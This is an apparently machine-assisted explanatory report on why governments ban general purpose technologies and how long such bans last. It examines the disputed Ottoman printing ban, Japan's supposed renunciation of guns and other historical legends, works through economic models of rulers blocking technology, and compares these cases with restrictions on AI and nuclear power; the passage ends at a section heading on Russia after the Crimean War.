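# Why governments ban general purpose technologies, and how long the bans last

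## What counts as banning a general purpose technology?

A general purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples. Governments have at times tried to stop or slow such technologies, or the early machines that grew into them. Their targets have included looms, cars, nuclear reactors, gene splicing and encryption software, and their reasons have ranged from protecting weavers' wages to fear of a reactor accident. In recent years, some governments have also restricted AI models.

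A ban is a rule by a public authority that forbids people to make, own, use or supply a technology. Its durability is how long it stayed in force and how far people obeyed it during that time. These definitions are hard to apply because writers on the subject use "ban" both for a law that closes a whole industry and for an order that takes one website offline for a month. They also often accept a government's stated reason for a ban, and some of the bans they cite most may never have existed.

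### Electricity, nuclear power and AI

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave "general purpose technology" its standard meaning in a 1995 paper. They defined it as a technology that most sectors use, that improves over time, and that spurs other people to invent things that would be worth less, or impossible, without it.

Electricity easily passes all three tests, which Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey apply in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. To see how pervasive it is, they suggest considering what stops working when a whole city loses power. It also improved over time, from crude magnetos and dynamos to the modern grid. Their best example of further invention is the factory floor. A steam-powered factory drove its machines from one central shaft, so the machines that needed the most power had to stand closest to it. Once each machine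 had its own electric motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which helped make Ford's assembly line possible.

According to Ruttan's *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), Edison introduced the first commercially successful power system in 1878, but electric motors in factories had no measurable effect on productivity until well into the twentieth century. From the early 1920s to the late 1950s, the power industry accounted for close to half of US productivity growth. In 1885, a government would have judged electricity mostly as a new form of lighting.

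Bekar and colleagues treat being a general purpose technology as a matter of degree. They say the electronic computer clearly was not one in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but that nobody can name the year it became one. Governments often act while a technology is still crude, so a history of bans has to include technologies that qualified only later and some serious candidates that never did.

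Nuclear power is one of those. Ruttan lists it among six general purpose technologies that American military spending brought forward, but much of what he reports counts against including it. Electric utilities did little nuclear research of their own, because they took a reactor to be "just another way to boil water". The industry seemed ready for rapid growth in the mid-1970s, and by the end of the decade worries about safety, health and the environment had stopped its expansion. Ruttan did not expect it to cut costs enough to make electric power a leading source of growth again. (A *Review article* on his book of the same title called its research too casual to support its conclusions, so his list deserves limited weight anyway.)

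Bekar and colleagues also require that a general purpose technology have no close substitutes, which the 1995 definition does not. Electricity meets this requirement because nothing else can run a computer, but a nuclear plant doesn't because coal, gas and water can produce the same current.

The improvement test is the hardest one to apply to nuclear power. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, from the research group AI Impacts, reports that reactors at first got cheaper in the normal way, with each doubling of total capacity cutting the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants and discouraged small experiments with new designs, so engineers learned more slowly how to build cheaply and safely. If that is right, nuclear power fails the test partly because governments restricted it, and a list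 of bans that left it out would miss a case where restriction kept a technology from qualifying.

Economists' views on whether AI is a general purpose technology have changed quickly. In 2024, Bresnahan's *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* described AI's early commercial uses as narrow but extremely profitable, and argued that AI still needed new innovations before it could serve many sectors. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, found "suggestive evidence" that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, is a general purpose technology. *AI and the Economy* (2026) and *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) say without hedging that AI satisfies all three conditions.

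Surveys give different estimates of how pervasive AI is, but they all show its use rising. By September 2026 more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The US Census Bureau, which asks a representative sample of firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks, gets lower figures. Its October 2026 data, charted in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), put the share at 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% among firms with 20 to 49. The Census figures are the safer guide, and they too have risen steadily through the year.

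The evidence for improvement is stronger. Baily and colleagues report that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024, and that the price of computing power on graphics chips fell by about 24% a year for 17 years. They cite software agents that write and test code, and robots that take instructions from AI models, as evidence that AI leads to further invention. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* puts private AI investment in the United States at $109 billion in 2024 and $286 billion in 2025, but investment is better evidence of what firms expect than of what they have invented. AI also has a shorter record of leading to inventions than electricity does. Even so, AI passes all three tests, while nuclear power, the technology people most often compare it with, arguably does not.

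### Six forms of restriction

Public authorities restrict technologies in six main ways, and most of the measures that people call bans belong to the milder ones.

- A total ban forbids the technology outright, as Italy did with nuclear power.
- A moratorium is a ban that its makers intend to be temporary, until a date or until some condition is met. Many American towns and counties have paused the approval of new data centers in this way, and *Moratorium Nation*, an inventory of such local pauses, says that most run for 6 to 12 months.
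- Licensing forbids a technology except to those whom the authority approves. Nobody may build a nuclear power plant in the United States without a federal license.
- A use ban forbids one application and leaves the rest lawful. The European Union's AI Act forbids systems that score people on their social behavior and lead to unjustified treatment, while the same models remain available for other work.
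- A ban on one product removes a single firm's version. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month.
- Access denial keeps a technology from certain people, usually foreigners, while others may use it. The main tool is the export control, such as the rules that keep advanced chip-making machines from China. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) credits those rules with delaying China's development of advanced chips.

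Real measures mix these forms. An export control uses lists of controlled goods, license requirements and promises about end use, so it acts as licensing for the seller and access denial for the buyer. A measure's form also doesn't determine how severe it is. AI Impacts estimates that American safety oversight raised the cost of building a nuclear plant about tenfold, and a license on those terms can stop construction nearly as well as a prohibition. The form does matter for measuring durability, because a moratorium that ends on its planned date has worked as intended, while a total ban that ends after the same interval has failed.

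One reason total bans are so rare is that a general purpose technology is, as Bekar and colleagues describe it, an evolving body of knowledge that many devices embody. Commercial electricity needed the dynamo, the alternator, the rotary converter, the transformer and the transmission line, and none of them alone was the critical invention. Lawmakers, however, have to name something that an inspector can find, so they name a specific product, such as a loom or a chatbot. AI Impacts argues that inspection is particularly difficult for AI, because a data center that is training an AI model may look just like one that is updating a search engine, whereas a half-built reactor is hard to mistake for anything else.

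A total ban on a general purpose technology would also disrupt hundreds of groups of users, often including the army and the tax office, while the fear behind a ban usually concerns only one or two uses. Italy could give up nuclear reactors because other power stations made the same electricity, but it could not have given up electricity itself. The clearest example of a total ban concerns a borderline general purpose technology, probably because a close substitute makes a technology both less "general purpose" and less disruptive to ban.

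Even severe proposals to restrict AI do not forbid it. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines a regime that would limit how much computing power developers may use to train models. The regime would gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers and restrict research that makes AI more capable in general. People could keep using existing AI systems.

### Four motives, and how to find the real one

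Four motives account for most of the cases. The jobs motive is to protect the livelihoods of people whose work a technology would take over. The privacy motive is to stop others from collecting or exploiting information about people. The safety motive is to prevent physical harm from accidents, slow damage to health or deliberate misuse. The sovereignty motive is to keep political control at home, to avoid depending on foreigners, or to deny them an advantage. The same technology can attract opposite motives. For example, people who care about privacy want strong encryption, while governments that restrict it usually want to keep reading messages.

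Governments seldom give all their reasons for abandoning a technology, and people later misjudge those reasons, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). When a state gives up a promising technology because of its risks, he says, people tend to conclude that the technology would never have worked and that the state knew it. Maas also finds cases driven mainly by bureaucratic infighting or diplomatic haggling, which had little to do with the technology itself.

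To find the motive behind a measure, it helps to ask what reason its makers gave in the text, who pressed for it and who gained from it, and what change ended it. Each answer can mislead on its own, since a government can write any preamble it likes and people can profit from a law they never asked for. The ending is usually the best evidence, because a measure that rests on one motive should survive unrelated changes and fall when that motive goes away.

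A hypothetical country bans motor lorries in 1908. The law's preamble cites the danger to pedestrians. The carters' association had petitioned for the law for years, and its members keep the haulage trade while the ban lasts. Until 1921, all the country's petrol comes from an unfriendly neighbor. The country's first oil refinery opens that year, and parliament repeals the law within three months, although lorries are no safer than before and the carters are furious.

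The preamble suggests that the motive for the ban was safety, the petition suggests jobs, and the repeal suggests sovereignty. If safety had kept the law in place, parliament should have waited for better brakes before repealing it. If the carters had kept it in place, it should have stayed in force after the refinery opened, since the refinery did not help them. Only the fear of depending on foreign petrol accounts for a repeal in 1921, so sovereignty is the most likely motive, though pressure from the carters may well explain why parliament acted in 1908 and not in 1903.

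That answer could still be wrong. The refinery's owners may have wanted customers and had more influence than the carters, in which case the law always served whichever lobby was stronger. Cabinet papers from 1908 showing concern about petrol would support the sovereignty reading, while papers from 1921 recording the refinery's donations would weaken it. The third question also doesn't help when a new regime repeals its predecessor's laws wholesale, or when a ban is still in force.

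### Which bans get counted

Bans that are still in force also complicate estimates of how long bans last. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Futility of Prohibition* that bans on technology rarely last, and that they have become shorter as technology has sped up. His evidence is a chart of the length of each ban against the year it began, which includes only bans that have ended. Suppose a government adopts ten bans in one year, and five end after two years while the other five are still in force after forty. Kelly's method gives an average length of 2 years, but the average for all ten is at least 21.

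The method would also produce a downward trend even if bans had not become shorter, though they may have. A ban that began ten years before Kelly drew the chart could appear on it only if it had lasted ten years or less, while one that began in 1600 could appear even if it had lasted four centuries.

Success can also make a ban easy to overlook. Maas points out that historians can count only documented cases of restraint, and that people remember frightening new weapons much better than the weapons nobody built, which end up as "obscure footnotes". He argues that this leads people to underestimate how often restraint has happened. A restriction that stops a technology early enough may also keep it off every list of general purpose technologies, as nearly happened with nuclear power.

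The historical record also includes legends about bans that never existed. Maas reports that inventors and investors in England avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Historians also dispute the most famous case, the Ottoman ban on printing. Even when writers agree that a ban existed, they may disagree about how long it lasted. Kelly says the Japanese shoguns' ban on guns lasted a century, while Maas says it lasted 250 years.

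The rule for selecting cases also affects which motives appear in a collection. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for actors who gave up a valuable technology because it would have harmed others. This rule suits the study of ethical restraint, but it excludes cases such as a guild blocking a machine to protect its own members, so the collection cannot show how often people have restricted technologies to protect jobs.

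Demands for bans that governments refused are the hardest cases to count, because they leave no law behind. British textile workers asked for protection against machines and Parliament refused, but that refusal is famous only because riots followed, and most refusals had no riots. A list of adopted bans can be used to measure how long bans last, if it includes those still in force, but not how often demands for a ban succeed.

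## Did the most famous bans really happen?

People arguing about restricting AI often cite four stories: that Ottoman sultans forbade printing, that Japan gave up the gun, that Elizabeth I turned away the inventor of the knitting machine to protect hand knitters, and that the city of Danzig drowned the inventor of a ribbon loom. None of these stories is accurate as usually told, although two are based on real but much narrower restrictions.

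### The Ottoman ban on printing

In the usual version, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in Arabic characters in 1485 on pain of death, his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and Muslims in the Ottoman Empire did not use the press until 1727. You On AI Field Guide's *The Ottoman Printing Ban* presents this story as fact. It blames scribes, clerics and the sultan together, and attributes resistance to new technology today to the same forces.

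Kathryn Schwartz, a historian of the Middle East, came across the claim that Ottoman sultans banned printing while reading for a graduate exam. She knew many Ottoman decrees but had never seen that one. For *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), she followed the citations back to the first person to make the claim. Her teacher Ann Blair described the search in a 2023 *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*.

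The story of the Ottoman printing ban traces back to André Thevet, a French friar who published a collection of famous lives in 1584. Thevet wrote that Bayezid had forbidden the Turks to use printed books, on pain of death, in 1483, and that Selim had confirmed the order in 1515. He gave no source. The modern version dates the first decree to 1485 and says it banned printing books, not using them. Thevet had spent about a year in Istanbul, but he knew no Arabic, and the man who actually wrote one of his travel books had sued him for withholding credit.

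In the late eighteenth century an official at the French royal library supported the claim by citing an ordinance of 1515 and manuscript notes that nobody can identify. Schwartz suspected that his real source was Thevet. The claim spread because it was useful to Europeans, who liked it because it made the East look backward, and to Ottoman historians of the nineteenth century, who used the history of printing to argue that a modern state had to limit the influence of religion. In the twentieth century Bernard Lewis, one of the best-known historians of the region, lent the claim his authority.

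Sabev's *The Müteferrika Press* (2025) records that two Italians who knew Istanbul at first hand around 1680 had already denied that a ban was the reason the Turks did not print. Count Marsigli thought the Turks worried about the livelihoods of copyists, and the Venetian envoy Donado thought they feared that dealing with Christians would profane their sacred things.

Nobody has found either decree, but that proves little, because the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553 (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, 2010). The sultans' actions are better evidence, and Leber gives several examples in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*. In 1483, the year Thevet gives for the first decree, Bayezid received a printed Italian geography book as a gift. In 1493 two Jewish brothers from Spain opened a Hebrew press in Istanbul. The closing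 note of their first book asked God to help Bayezid and enhance his rule, which would be odd if printing carried the death penalty. Jewish printers published more than 460 titles in the empire during the sixteenth century.

The Ottoman sultan Murad III ordered his officials in 1588 to protect the trade of two Italian merchants, the Bandini brothers, who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. People had been forcing open their shipments and taking the goods for little or no payment.

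The weaker claim that people could print, but not in Arabic type, is harder to dismiss. The French naturalist Pierre Belon, who was in Istanbul in the late 1540s, reported that Jewish printers worked under this rule, and the Czech traveler Kryštof Harant repeated it half a century later. Leber distrusts both men because they also wrote that the Jewish presses printed in Greek, Latin and other European languages, although every surviving book from those presses that century is in Hebrew letters. Harant may also have copied Belon. Sabev cites a better witness, the Jewish book collector Jacob Roman ibn Pekuda. In 1634 he planned to print an Arabic text in Hebrew letters, because nobody in those lands printed in Arabic type and "the Turks do not want it". He may have meant a law, a custom or a general dislike.

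In 1727, Sultan Ahmed III allowed İbrahim Müteferrika and a partner to print dictionaries, histories and books on medicine, geography and logic. The permission did not cover religious law, theology, commentary on the Qur'an or the traditions of the Prophet. Müteferrika, a convert to Islam from Transylvania, had written a treatise on the benefits of printing.

Coşgel and colleagues, economists who built a model of rulers' legitimacy on this case, concede that there is no proof the edict of 1485 was issued, but argue that "some type of severe restriction" must have existed. Before the eighteenth century, the only printed books in Arabic script in the empire came from abroad. Ignorance of the technology can't explain this, because Jews and Armenians were running presses in Istanbul and Italian printers had already printed in Arabic type. The economists also cite the 1727 decree, which does sound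 like the end of a prohibition. In it, the sultan promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and never hidden again.

I would give this argument more weight if demand for printed books had been strong, but the evidence suggests it was weak. In the 1670s the French scholar Antoine Galland saw a handsome printed edition of Avicenna's medical textbook go unsold for a long time at an Istanbul bookseller's, though it was priced far below the manuscripts. The Medici press in Rome, which had printed it, still had 810 copies in an eighteenth-century inventory. If a ban had been holding back strong demand, printing should have grown quickly once the ban ended. But Istanbul's Turkish presses printed only twenty-four books, in about 13,000 copies, between 1727 and 1800, according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*. Ayalon also describes a Christian press in Aleppo, an Ottoman city,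 that began printing in Arabic type in 1706, two decades before the permission. Schwartz concluded that Müteferrika put the decree into his first book to promote his press, so its language about the bride may be partly advertising.

However, the sales figures don't include religious books, which most readers wanted but the sultan had excluded. Slow sales of dictionaries and histories therefore don't show how well a locally printed Qur'an would have sold. An informal limit on Arabic type before 1727 is plausible, but it is not plausible that a sultan banned it on pain of death for 242 years.

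The exclusion of religious books is the best-documented Ottoman restriction on printing. Officials confiscated or sent back imported Qur'ans in the nineteenth century, and a government document of 1872 still described printing and trading the Qur'an as forbidden. The first officially approved printed edition came out in 1874. The historian Ahmed Cevdet explained that people had thought pressing the sacred text was an insult to it, until they considered that bookbinders pressed the Qur'an too. This was a use ban, and its motive, respect for a holy book, has little to do with jobs, privacy, safety or sovereignty.

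### Japan and the gun

The Japanese story is much more recent. In 1979 Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, published *Giving Up the Gun*, which argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637 and went back to the sword. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Some of Perrin's readers hoped the world might give up nuclear weapons in the same way. American advocates of gun control later cited Japan as a model, and their opponents cited it as proof that only a dictatorship could disarm its people, but neither side doubted that Japan had given up guns.

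Japanese historians have been rejecting Perrin's account since the 1980s, and *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) sets out their findings in English. The warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi did order peasants to surrender swords, bows, spears and firearms in 1588. But the order's next article mentioned only swords, and officials made no concerted effort to collect guns. Their main concern was that warriors and peasants should look different in public.

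Peasants kept their guns. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, a territory under its own lord, they had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000, while the domain's warriors had 200. Even the great uprising of 1637 to 1638, which Perrin treats as the point when the country turned away from guns, did not lead to disarmament. The lord of Karatsu took 324 firearms from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639.

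Such counts survive only for some places, so they can't supply a national total. One of the highest, 436 guns among 955 households in 1745, comes from a mountain district where people hunted. The counts are still enough to refute the claim that Japan was almost free of guns. They don't refute the weaker claim that Japanese armies lost interest in improving their guns, but a long peace would explain that without any ban.

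The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1867, did license guns strictly. Villagers' guns nominally belonged to the domain, which kept a register of them. The village decided who could hold one, and in one case the villagers took a gun away from a man they judged selfish and gave it to someone they trusted. Villagers also sealed guns that nobody was using. Peasants could shoot animals that ate the crops, but an ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used weapons in a quarrel over land or water. Lords mostly avoided firing on peasants, and peasants who rose against them usually fired guns only as signals.

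The Japanese kept their guns but mostly stopped shooting each other. This arrangement worked partly because courts settled disputes between villages and the domains took over protecting people from bandits, so villagers had less reason to carry weapons. It lasted until the nineteenth century, when growing numbers of landless outlaws acquired guns illegally. Japan's present gun laws come from the Allied occupation after the Second World War. By March 1946 the authorities had confiscated more than 380,000 hunting rifles, and a near-total ban on civilian firearms followed that June.

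### Queen Elizabeth and the knitting machine

In 1589, William Lee, supposedly a curate from Calverton near Nottingham, invented the stocking frame, a machine that knitted stockings. He took it to Elizabeth I and asked for a patent. She refused because the machine would ruin the poor people who lived by knitting.

The World Bank told this story in its *World Development Report* for 2019, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used it to open a chapter of *Why Nations Fail* (2012). Conversable Economist's *The story of William Lee and his knitting machine* (2019) checked their references. The World Bank cited a county history, but the quotation did not appear in the online version. Acemoglu and Robinson cited a village website that tells Lee's life story in the first person.

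The oldest source the blog found is an 1831 history of the knitting trade by the trade union leader Gravenor Henson. His informants included a Mr Hardy, who had become an apprentice in 1711, and an old stocking maker who had started under Queen Anne. Their accounts agreed, but both men had entered the trade more than a century after the royal audience, and Henson gave Elizabeth's answer only as what she "is said" to have replied. He also wanted the government of his own day to protect workers' wages, so the story of a queen with "too much love to my poor people" helped his case. The blog rates the quotation about as well founded as many others of that age, which is a low standard. Science Museum Group's *William Lee* finds no clear evidence that Lee was even a clergyman.

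If Henson's account is right, the queen went on to say that she might have granted a patent for silk stockings, which would affect few people, but that the sole right to make stockings for all her subjects was too much to give to one man. Parliament was angry at the time about the monopolies she had granted to courtiers, and when members heard the full list in 1601, one asked whether bread was on it.

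Refusing Lee a patent denied him an exclusive right but did not ban his machine. He kept using it and improved it until it could knit silk. He later moved to France at the invitation of the king's chief minister and died there in 1610. The refusal may have cost Lee his fortune, but the stocking frame was an established method of production in England by the 1620s.

### The drowned inventor of Danzig

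The grimmest of these stories has the weakest evidence. Karl Marx repeated it in *Capital* (1867), quoting a book by the Italian abbot Secondo Lancellotti that was printed in Venice in 1636. Lancellotti wrote that a man named Anton Müller had seen a machine in Danzig about fifty years earlier that wove four to six pieces at once. According to Lancellotti, the mayor feared that it would put workmen out of work and had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned.

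The evidence is one man's report, which an abbot in another country published long afterwards. The report does not name the victim and is unclear about how he died. Some later writers have mistaken Müller, the witness, for the inventor. The date is also uncertain. Counting back from 1636 puts the killing in the 1580s, but Marx believed that Lancellotti wrote the passage in 1579, which would move the killing to about 1529. A secret murder might leave no trace in a city's records, so finding no mention of it there would not settle whether it happened. The fear of unemployment in the story is believable, since authorities elsewhere did issue edicts against ribbon looms.

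### Which examples survive

None of the four cases can be listed as a total ban on a general purpose technology. Guns aren't a general purpose technology anyway, since most of the economy has no use for them. The Ottoman case can be listed as a ban on one use, printing religious books, and the Japanese case as licensing. Lee's patent and the Danzig murder don't belong on the list at all.

The corrections weaken arguments on both sides of the AI debate. The Ottoman case is a favorite example of people who warn that a ban can leave a country centuries behind, but it doesn't support them, because Ottoman presses stayed small for decades after the sultan permitted them. Japan is also no longer good evidence that a society can renounce a powerful technology. Without these two cases, the early part of the record has fewer very long bans, which weakens Kevin Kelly's claim that bans have become shorter.

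The case that rulers banned machines to protect workers' jobs loses its two most quotable stories, the queen's speech and the drowned inventor, and has to rest on the surviving edicts.

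## When does a ruler gain by blocking a technology?

A ruler who lives on taxes should want his subjects to have productive machines, because richer subjects can pay more tax. If he forbids a useful technology, he must value something more than the lost revenue. Economists have built two formal models of what that might be. In one, the ruler fears the technology will make him easier to overthrow. In the other, he fears it will weaken the groups who get his subjects to pay taxes. Both describe a form of the sovereignty motive, since the ruler gives up wealth to keep control.

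### A ruler who fears replacement

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, call this fear the political replacement effect. Their ruler takes a fixed share of whatever the citizens produce, and every period runs in the same order:

1. The ruler decides whether to adopt a new technology. It costs nothing and multiplies output by g, a number above 1.
2. Chance sets the cost of removing him, measured as a share of output. The cost can be negative if he is so incompetent that the country would gain from his going.
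3. The citizens see the cost and decide whether to replace him. A deposed ruler gets nothing from then on.
4. If a new ruler comes in, he makes his own choice about the technology, and he always adopts it.

Everything depends on an assumption about step 2. If the ruler has adopted the technology, the cost of removing him is equally likely to fall anywhere between m − ½ and m + ½, where m measures his advantage as the incumbent. If he has refused it, the middle of the range moves from m to s × m, where s is at least 1. The larger s is, the more safety he gives up by letting things change. (The paper's own letters for g, m and s are α, μ and γ, which the legitimacy model below uses for other things.)

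Acemoglu and Robinson offer three reasons why s might be larger than 1. New technology often enriches rivals, such as factory owners, who can spend the money on a bid for power. A ruler also knows which regions are restless and keeps his soldiers there, but that knowledge goes out of date when new industries create new winners and losers. A ruler who has survived so far has also shown that he suits the old conditions, but he may not suit new ones.

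Rulers have had reason for this fear. In an earlier working paper, Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) describe the Ottoman sultan Selim III, who began military and financial reforms in 1792. Groups threatened by the reforms joined forces and deposed him in 1807, using a religious ruling to justify it.

If the ruler has adopted the technology, a newcomer can offer the citizens nothing extra, so they remove him only when the cost is negative. He survives with probability ½ + m. If he has refused, a newcomer would also bring the gain g − 1, so the citizens remove him whenever the cost is below that. He survives with probability ½ + sm − (g − 1). (Neither probability can go above 1 or below 0.) The ruler therefore adopts the technology if

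g × (½ + m) ≥ ½ + sm − (g − 1).

The left side is his chance of survival multiplied by the larger output he would then tax, and the right side is his chance of survival with output unchanged. Suppose the technology raises output by a tenth, so g is 1.1, and s is 3.

| Ruler's advantage (m) | Survives if he adopts | Survives if he refuses | Value of adopting | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
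| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopts |
| 0.2 | 70% | 100% | 0.77 | 1.00 | Refuses |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |

The weakest ruler adopts the technology because his subjects would be even more likely to remove him if he refused, and the strongest adopts it because nobody can remove him either way. A ruler of middling strength is safe only as long as nothing changes, so he gives up a 10% increase in revenue and blocks the technology. With these numbers, rulers refuse when m is between about 0.08 and 0.41. Someone who cared only about total output would always adopt the technology.

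The threat of foreign invasion narrows that range. Suppose a country's chance of escaping invasion rises in proportion to its output. Adopting the technology then raises both the ruler's tax base and his chance of escaping invasion by a tenth, so g on the left side becomes g². Rulers now refuse only when m lies between about 0.11 and 0.33. A ruler at 0.35 now adopts the technology, but the one at 0.2 still refuses.

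Acemoglu and Robinson also add an income from power that does not grow with technology, such as rents from land worked by serfs. The larger this income, the more a ruler loses if he is removed from power, and the more likely he is to block the technology. An educated workforce makes him less likely to block it, because educated workers raise the income the technology would bring.

Nobody has measured m or s for an actual government, which is the model's weak point. Acemoglu and Robinson give the nineteenth-century United States a low m, Britain and late nineteenth-century Germany a high one, and Russia and Austria-Hungary something in between. In the model, both very weak and very secure rulers adopt technology, so it is easy to choose a value of m afterwards that fits what happened. Acemoglu and Robinson call their reading of the history speculative. Prussia is a somewhat better case because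 they can point to a separate event. Its landowners opposed industry in the east until the middle of the century, and dropped their opposition after they formed an alliance with industrialists that protected their power.

### A ruler who depends on others for legitimacy

*Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2011) models a ruler who has trouble collecting taxes. He sets them at the highest level his subjects will bear without a revolt, but part of the money never reaches him because people hide their wealth, collectors steal and force is expensive. He loses less if people accept his right to rule, so he pays two groups, who might be clergy, soldiers, nobles or officials, to support him.

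| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | the level of technology |
| T(θ) | the tax the ruler demands, which rises with θ |
| p(θ) | his chance of surviving a foreign threat, which also rises with θ |
| L | his legitimacy |
| δ(L) | the share of taxes lost in collection, which falls as L rises |
| xA, xB | the amount of support he buys from each group |
| wA, wB | the price of a unit of each group's support |
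| α, β | how much L rises, in percent, when A's or B's effective support rises by 1% |
| γ, η | how much the effectiveness of A's or B's support changes, in percent, when θ rises by 1% (negative if the technology harms it) |
| R | the ruler's net income |

Equation 5 in the paper gives his legitimacy, and equation 6 gives his income:

L = (θ^γ × xA)^α × (θ^η × xB)^β

R = p(θ) × T(θ) × [1 − δ(L)] − wA × xA − wB × xB

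In equations 7 and 8, the ruler buys support from each group until the last unit brings in as much extra tax as it costs. Equations 9 and 10 substitute these amounts into his income, R, which then depends only on technology.

The next step is to ask what a slightly better technology does to R. The ruler has already bought the best amounts of support, so small adjustments to xA and xB make no difference to his income, and the calculation can hold them fixed. (Economists call this the envelope theorem.) With xA and xB fixed, equation 5 implies that a 1% rise in θ changes legitimacy by αγ + βη percent. Call that sum ε, the elasticity of legitimacy. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Equation 11 is then

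dR/dθ = p′T(1 − δ) + pT′(1 − δ) − pTδ′ × εL/θ,

where a prime marks a rate of change. The first term is the gain from surviving foreign threats more often, and the second is the gain from a larger tax. The last has the same sign as ε, because δ′ is negative. Multiplying everything by θ/(pT), which is positive, turns the rates of change into elasticities. Let u be the elasticity of survival (θp′/p), v the elasticity of tax (θT′/T), and d the legitimacy-loss term (−δ′L), which measures how quickly lost legitimacy turns into lost taxes. The ruler accepts the technology if

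(1 − δ)(u + v) + dε > 0,

or in other words if ε is above the threshold −(1 − δ)(u + v)/d. The threshold is always negative, so he will put up with some loss of legitimacy, but only up to a point.

Suppose a ruler keeps 70% of the taxes he collects, with a survival elasticity of 0.1, a tax elasticity of 0.3 and a legitimacy-loss term of 0.5. His threshold for the legitimacy elasticity is −0.7 × (0.1 + 0.3) / 0.5 = −0.56, so he refuses the technology if the elasticity is −0.7 and accepts it if it is −0.3.

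In money terms, suppose the ruler can expect to demand 1,000 crowns in taxes, after allowing for the risk of losing his throne. A 1% improvement in technology brings him 2.80 crowns through higher taxes and better odds of keeping his throne. But it also leads people to stop paying 3.50 crowns in taxes if the legitimacy elasticity is −0.7, or 1.50 crowns if it is −0.3.

If a neighboring country rearms and the survival elasticity rises to 0.3, the threshold falls to −0.7 × 0.6 / 0.5 = −0.84, and the gain rises to 4.20 crowns. The ruler with an elasticity of −0.7 now also accepts the technology.

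This assumes the other terms stay fixed, but a real threat of war might change them. A ruler expecting an invasion may need his nobles or clergy more, which would make ε more negative as the threshold falls. The condition also describes a small improvement in technology, so it is only a rough guide to something as large as a national railway network.

In this model, unlike the others, a refusal can end without anyone campaigning for the technology. If group A loses its importance to the ruler, or he finds a new group B that the technology leaves unharmed, ε rises towards zero and he accepts the technology. Coşgel and colleagues apply the model to the Ottoman ban on printing, but that ban probably never existed in the form they describe, so their Russian case is the better test.

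### Railways in Russia and Austria

Count Kankrin, finance minister to Nicholas I of Russia (ruled 1825–1855), opposed railways, and his remarks support both models. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, he rejected proposals for lines because they encouraged "frequent and useless travel, thus fostering the restless spirit of our age", which sounds like fear of revolt. Coşgel and colleagues quote him complaining that railways "increase the equality among the social estates", which sounds like concern for the nobles.

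The tsar needed those nobles to police the peasants, collect the taxes on farming and supply recruits for the army. They also held many of the top posts in the state. In a sample of mid-century service records, half of the highest officials owned at least 20 serfs. In the legitimacy model's terms, groups A and B were largely the same people, and railways threatened both.

Nicholas still built railways. Acemoglu and Robinson write that Russia built only one line in his reign, but Coşgel and colleagues mention two. The first, finished in 1837, ran from St Petersburg to the tsars' summer resorts. Nicholas ordered the second, from St Petersburg to Moscow, in 1842 against the advice of his ministers.

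Neither model easily explains the Moscow line. A tsar who mainly feared that railways would spread revolution would probably not have linked his two main cities, and a tsar who could not risk offending his officials would have listened to them. One possible explanation is that a state-controlled line can carry soldiers as well as agitators. The model in *The political reception of innovations* (Frieden and Silve, 2021) allows for this sort of response, since a ruling elite can take over an innovation, encourage it, tax it, regulate it or block it, depending on features such as how easy it is to copy or conceal.

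Russia therefore had no railway ban. Instead, the government refused most applications for industrial loans unless the applicant's family was well connected, while lending freely to landowners. This slowed industry, but it does not count as a ban when measuring how long bans last.

Austria came closer to a real prohibition. When Emperor Francis I received plans for a steam railway, he refused consent "lest revolution might come into the country". That stated reason is the one the replacement model requires. His officials had also opposed large factories since the 1790s, because they thought an industrial working class would spread revolutionary ideas.

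The first steam line opened after Francis died in 1835, although his successor's government, under Metternich, otherwise kept the same policies until the revolution of 1848. This loosely resembles the model, in which a new ruler adopts what the old one refused and may then start refusing things himself. But in the model discontented citizens remove the ruler, whereas Francis died in office. Francis's cautious temperament would explain the episode about as well.

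Output figures give only weak support to the idea that the governments of Russia and Austria-Hungary held their countries back. *The Political Economy of Industrialization* (Shchukin, 2026) reprints Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per head, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. Between 1830 and 1860, Russia went from 7 to 8 and Austria-Hungary from 8 to 11, while Germany went from 9 to 15. But Italy, which Acemoglu and Robinson do not count among the blockers, was at 10 in 1860, just below Austria-Hungary, and was still below it in 1913, so a country could evidently industrialize slowly even when its ruler did not block the process.

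### Russia after the Crimean War

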